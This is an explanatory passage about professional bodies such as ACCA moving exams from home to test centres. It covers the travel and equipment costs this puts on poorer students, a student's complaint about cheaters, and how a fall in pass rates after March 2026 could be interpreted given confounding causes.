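For students with little money, the choice between taking an exam at home and at a test centre depends partly on who pays for the computer or the journey. Candidates without a suitable computer could not take the Indian test, and some students cannot afford to travel to a distant centre. An examining body could lend laptops or pay fares, but neither ACCA nor LSAC mentions help with travel costs in its rules on remote exams.

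Honest students benefit if cheating falls, even those who dislike travelling to an exam centre. One ACCA student told PQ Magazine that a cheating minority had "ruined it for the rest of us". Others planned to watch whether pass rates fell in the March 2026 exams, the first scheduled after the change.

A fall in pass rates would be hard to interpret, because it could result from less cheating, candidates being tired after long journeys, or a different mix of people taking the exam. ACCA could compare students who used to take exams at home with those who had always used a centre. If pass rates fell only in the first group, and fell as much for those who live near a centre as for those who live far away, less cheating would be a more likely explanation than travel. ACCA could also count the students who stopped booking exams after March, because the pass rates would not include them.
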